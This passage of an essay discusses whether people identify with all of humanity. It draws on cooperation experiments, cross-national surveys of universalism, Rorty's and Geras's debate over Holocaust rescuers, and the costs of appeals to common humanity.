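Identification with the world was weaker than identification with the nation or the local community in all six countries, but it still predicted how much people gave to the world account. Those with the highest possible score for world identification gave 1.77 more tokens than those with the lowest (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 2.55), after controlling for factors such as age, income, country and other loyalties. The link was strongest in Iran, and there was no sign of it in Russia.

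High scorers expected other people to give more, which accounts for about 40% of the link between identification and giving. *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, an earlier analysis of the same experiments, also found that identification predicts giving even after accounting for expectations. High scorers were also less accurate than low scorers in predicting how much others would give to the world account. Anderson allows a person to trust strangers who can give her no assurance, and people who extend this trust to the whole world apparently tend to be too hopeful.

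In these experiments, the same high scorers also gave more than low scorers at the local and national levels, by 1.34 tokens in a purely local game and 1.28 tokens to a national account. Strong attachment to the nation, by contrast, went with giving less locally. These results bear on the fear that someone who cares about humanity will neglect the people around her. In 2016 Theresa May, then the British prime minister, called people who see themselves as citizens of the world "citizens of nowhere".

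Even so, the experiments don't show that high scorers reason as a team. Putting a token in the world account costs the giver three quarters of a token and gives the other 11 people 2.75 tokens in total. Someone who values the others' gains at more than 3/11 of her own should therefore give, whatever she expects them to do. Ordinary altruism would produce the same choices as asking "What should we do?" It is also unclear whether identifying with the world leads people to give or the reverse. People answered the identity questions after making their decisions, and giving eight tokens to the world may make someone feel closer to it.

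The best way to settle this would be to strengthen people's identification with all of humanity and see whether they then gave more. Grimalda and colleagues report that simple prompts to think globally did not increase donations during the Covid-19 pandemic. They suspect that a longer, more sustained effort is needed, perhaps through education. According to The Psychologist, McFarland and his colleagues suggest that childhood affection without harsh punishment may help people develop this identification. If they are right, few adults can take up the wider identity just by deciding to, as sceptics about choosing between "I" and "we" would expect.

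Some evidence supports Anderson's idea that people can extend their identification outwards from the groups they already belong to. In *Local Reasons to Give Globally*, Buchan, Jeong and Ward ran a similar experiment in South Korea and the United States and found that strong identification with a local group can extend to the whole world. This happened mainly among people who were already very concerned about others, so local identification may not be enough by itself.

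The "world" in these games was only 12 people. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that the effect of group size depends on the game. In a public goods game, where ten cents given by one player returned five cents to everyone, people gave more in groups of 40 than in groups of four. Each ten-cent gift produced $2 in total in the larger group, but only 20 cents in the smaller one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator paid 10 cents to provide 30 cents shared among all the others, people cooperated less in groups of 11 than in pairs. The earlier example of cutting emissions is more like the second game, because each cut does a fixed amount of good, spread over billions of people.

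### Favouring compatriots

Larger surveys show how unusual full impartiality is. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) interviewed 63,788 people in 60 countries. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, between a stranger from their own country and an equally well-off person closer to them, such as a friend or neighbour. They also imagined dividing it between a stranger from their own country and one from anywhere in the world.

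About 26% of people split the money equally every time, while 17% never gave the more distant person more than a fifth. On average, people favoured compatriots over foreigners by a relatively large margin. The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Telling respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people made almost no difference, so a belief that closer people are more deserving doesn't seem to explain the favouritism.

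Real choices follow a similar pattern. In 2021, Angelo Romano and his colleagues reported an experiment in which 18,411 people from 42 nations played a Prisoner's Dilemma with partners from their own country, from other countries or of unknown nationality. People cooperated more with compatriots, and this preference was similar in strength across the countries tested.

Enke (2023) explains in *Moral Boundaries* that questions like these measure how steeply a person's concern falls as others become more distant from her, whatever its overall level. The 26% is therefore not the share of people who identify with humanity. Enke notes that a universalist may find all group identities equally important or equally unimportant. A man who feels nothing for anyone could split every sum in half, since his own money is never at stake. In the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, people who gave strangers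 an equal share were only about six percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave strangers nothing.

An unequal split can also be misleading evidence of whether someone identifies with humanity. Discussing an earlier survey of this kind, Boyer-Kassem and Duchene suggest in *How to properly measure moral universalism* that an American who gives more to the American may be trying to benefit both recipients equally in real terms. And if respondents have to imagine that the foreigner is as well off as an average American, they may not consider the poorest countries at all. Cappelen and colleagues also give a moral explanation, taken from Rawls, that people who cooperate under shared institutions owe one another something extra. If everyone could accept a rule that gives compatriots some priority, a person could follow it and still identify with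 humanity.

Differences between societies help explain where wide moral concern comes from. Enke reviews the theory that moral outlooks develop partly to support the kinds of cooperation people's livelihoods depend on. People who work mainly with relatives benefit from loyalty to the family, and people who trade with strangers benefit from impartial rules. Cappelen and colleagues find, as this theory predicts, that countries with tight kinship networks are less universalist. This supports part of Blunden and Lane's account, which traces universalist norms to the weakening of clans. But Cappelen and colleagues find no sign that the rich West is unusually universalist today. Several of the most universalist countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, so these norms are not confined to one civilization, wherever they first arose.

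Within countries, people who have lived longer under democracy also tend to be more universalist. That result depends on a correction for confused answers. The researchers concluded that 6.8% of respondents had probably reversed their choices, so they flipped those answers back. Without this correction, the link with years of democracy is no longer statistically significant, though most of the other findings are much the same.

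### Rorty, Geras and the rescuers

The philosopher Richard Rorty thought that humanity is too large a group to move people much. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he argues that solidarity is strongest when "us" means "something smaller and more local than the human race". He supposes that if the Danes and Italians who hid Jews from the Nazis had been asked why they took the risk, they would usually have mentioned a narrower tie, such as the person being a fellow Milanese, a member of the same trade union or a fellow parent of small children. To Rorty, "because she is a human being" sounds like a weak explanation of a generous act.

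He still wanted people to keep extending their sense of "us" to those they had thought of as "them", and he thought that novels and journalism help with this more than philosophical arguments about human nature do. He would have agreed with Anderson that people should identify with wider groups, but he doubted whether a "we" that includes all of humanity can do much to motivate anyone.

Norman Geras replied in *Solidarity in the Conversation of Humankind* (1995) that Rorty had guessed what the rescuers would say without checking their published testimony. Geras read it and found many rescuers who said they had helped because the person at the door was a human being, and very few who gave the kind of reason Rorty expected.

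The political scientist Kristen Monroe reached a similar conclusion from her own interviews. She found that rescuers most shared a sense "of belonging to one human family", a phrase that *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* quotes from her 1996 book. People who had not helped were less likely to have this feeling, according to an article on Films For Action (2018). Many rescuers also told Monroe that they felt they had no choice. Someone who sees a fugitive as family doesn't weigh the fugitive's life against the risk of discovery as a separate individual would, which is close to what Anderson means when she says that identity comes before the principle of choice.

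This is strong evidence against Rorty's guess, but weaker evidence about what caused the rescues. Rescuers gave their accounts decades later, when they had long been known for their actions, and may have come to see themselves as people who love humanity because they had rescued someone. Samuel and Pearl Oliner, who studied several hundred rescuers for *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), also asked what had first prompted them to act. They classed only 11% as responding mainly to a moral principle and 37% to the victim's distress. The other 52% had responded to the expectations of a group they belonged to, such as a church or a resistance network. Narrow loyalties may often have led people to their first rescue, even if they later explained it in universal terms.

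The setting matters too. The Nazis denied that Jews were fully human, so a Dutch farmer who said of Jews that "they were human beings" was contradicting the people hunting them. The words may have less force where nobody disputes them. Polluters generally agree that people in low-lying countries are human, but this alone seldom leads them to pollute less.

### Whose idea of humanity?

People who think of everyone as "we" may still have a narrow idea of what everyone is like. The psychologists Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel argued in 1999 that members of a group tend to treat their own characteristics as typical of any larger group that includes theirs. Others in the larger group then seem to fall short of a standard they did not help set. In a later study of German schoolteachers, primary and secondary teachers disagreed about which of them was more typical of teachers in general, and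 each group's view was more flattering to itself.

This is a serious problem for anyone who applies Anderson's test without consulting others. A person who asks whether all of humanity could accept her reason has to imagine how billions of strangers would respond, and she may imagine them as much like herself. A European official might think that everyone could accept a rule requiring families to keep their elderly relatives' money separate from their own, because everyone she knows does so. Sen's advice to consult outsiders is a good remedy, since they can say things she would not have imagined.

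Appeals to common humanity can also weaken people with a just complaint. Katharine Greenaway and her colleagues reported in 2011 that such appeals made members of groups that had suffered historical atrocities more forgiving towards the perpetrators' group, but less willing to take collective action for their own. Forgiveness may be welcome, but a group whose land was stolen may still need to campaign to get it back. If its members come to see the theft as something human beings do to one another, they may overlook who owes them what.

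The wife who thought only of her family's good faced the same danger on a smaller scale. Anderson thought she needed other groups in order to see that she had claims of her own, and people who identify with humanity may likewise need their narrower identities. For example, a tenant who thinks of her landlord as a fellow human being can still join a tenants' union, where she will probably find it easier to say which of his reasons for raising the rent she could not accept.
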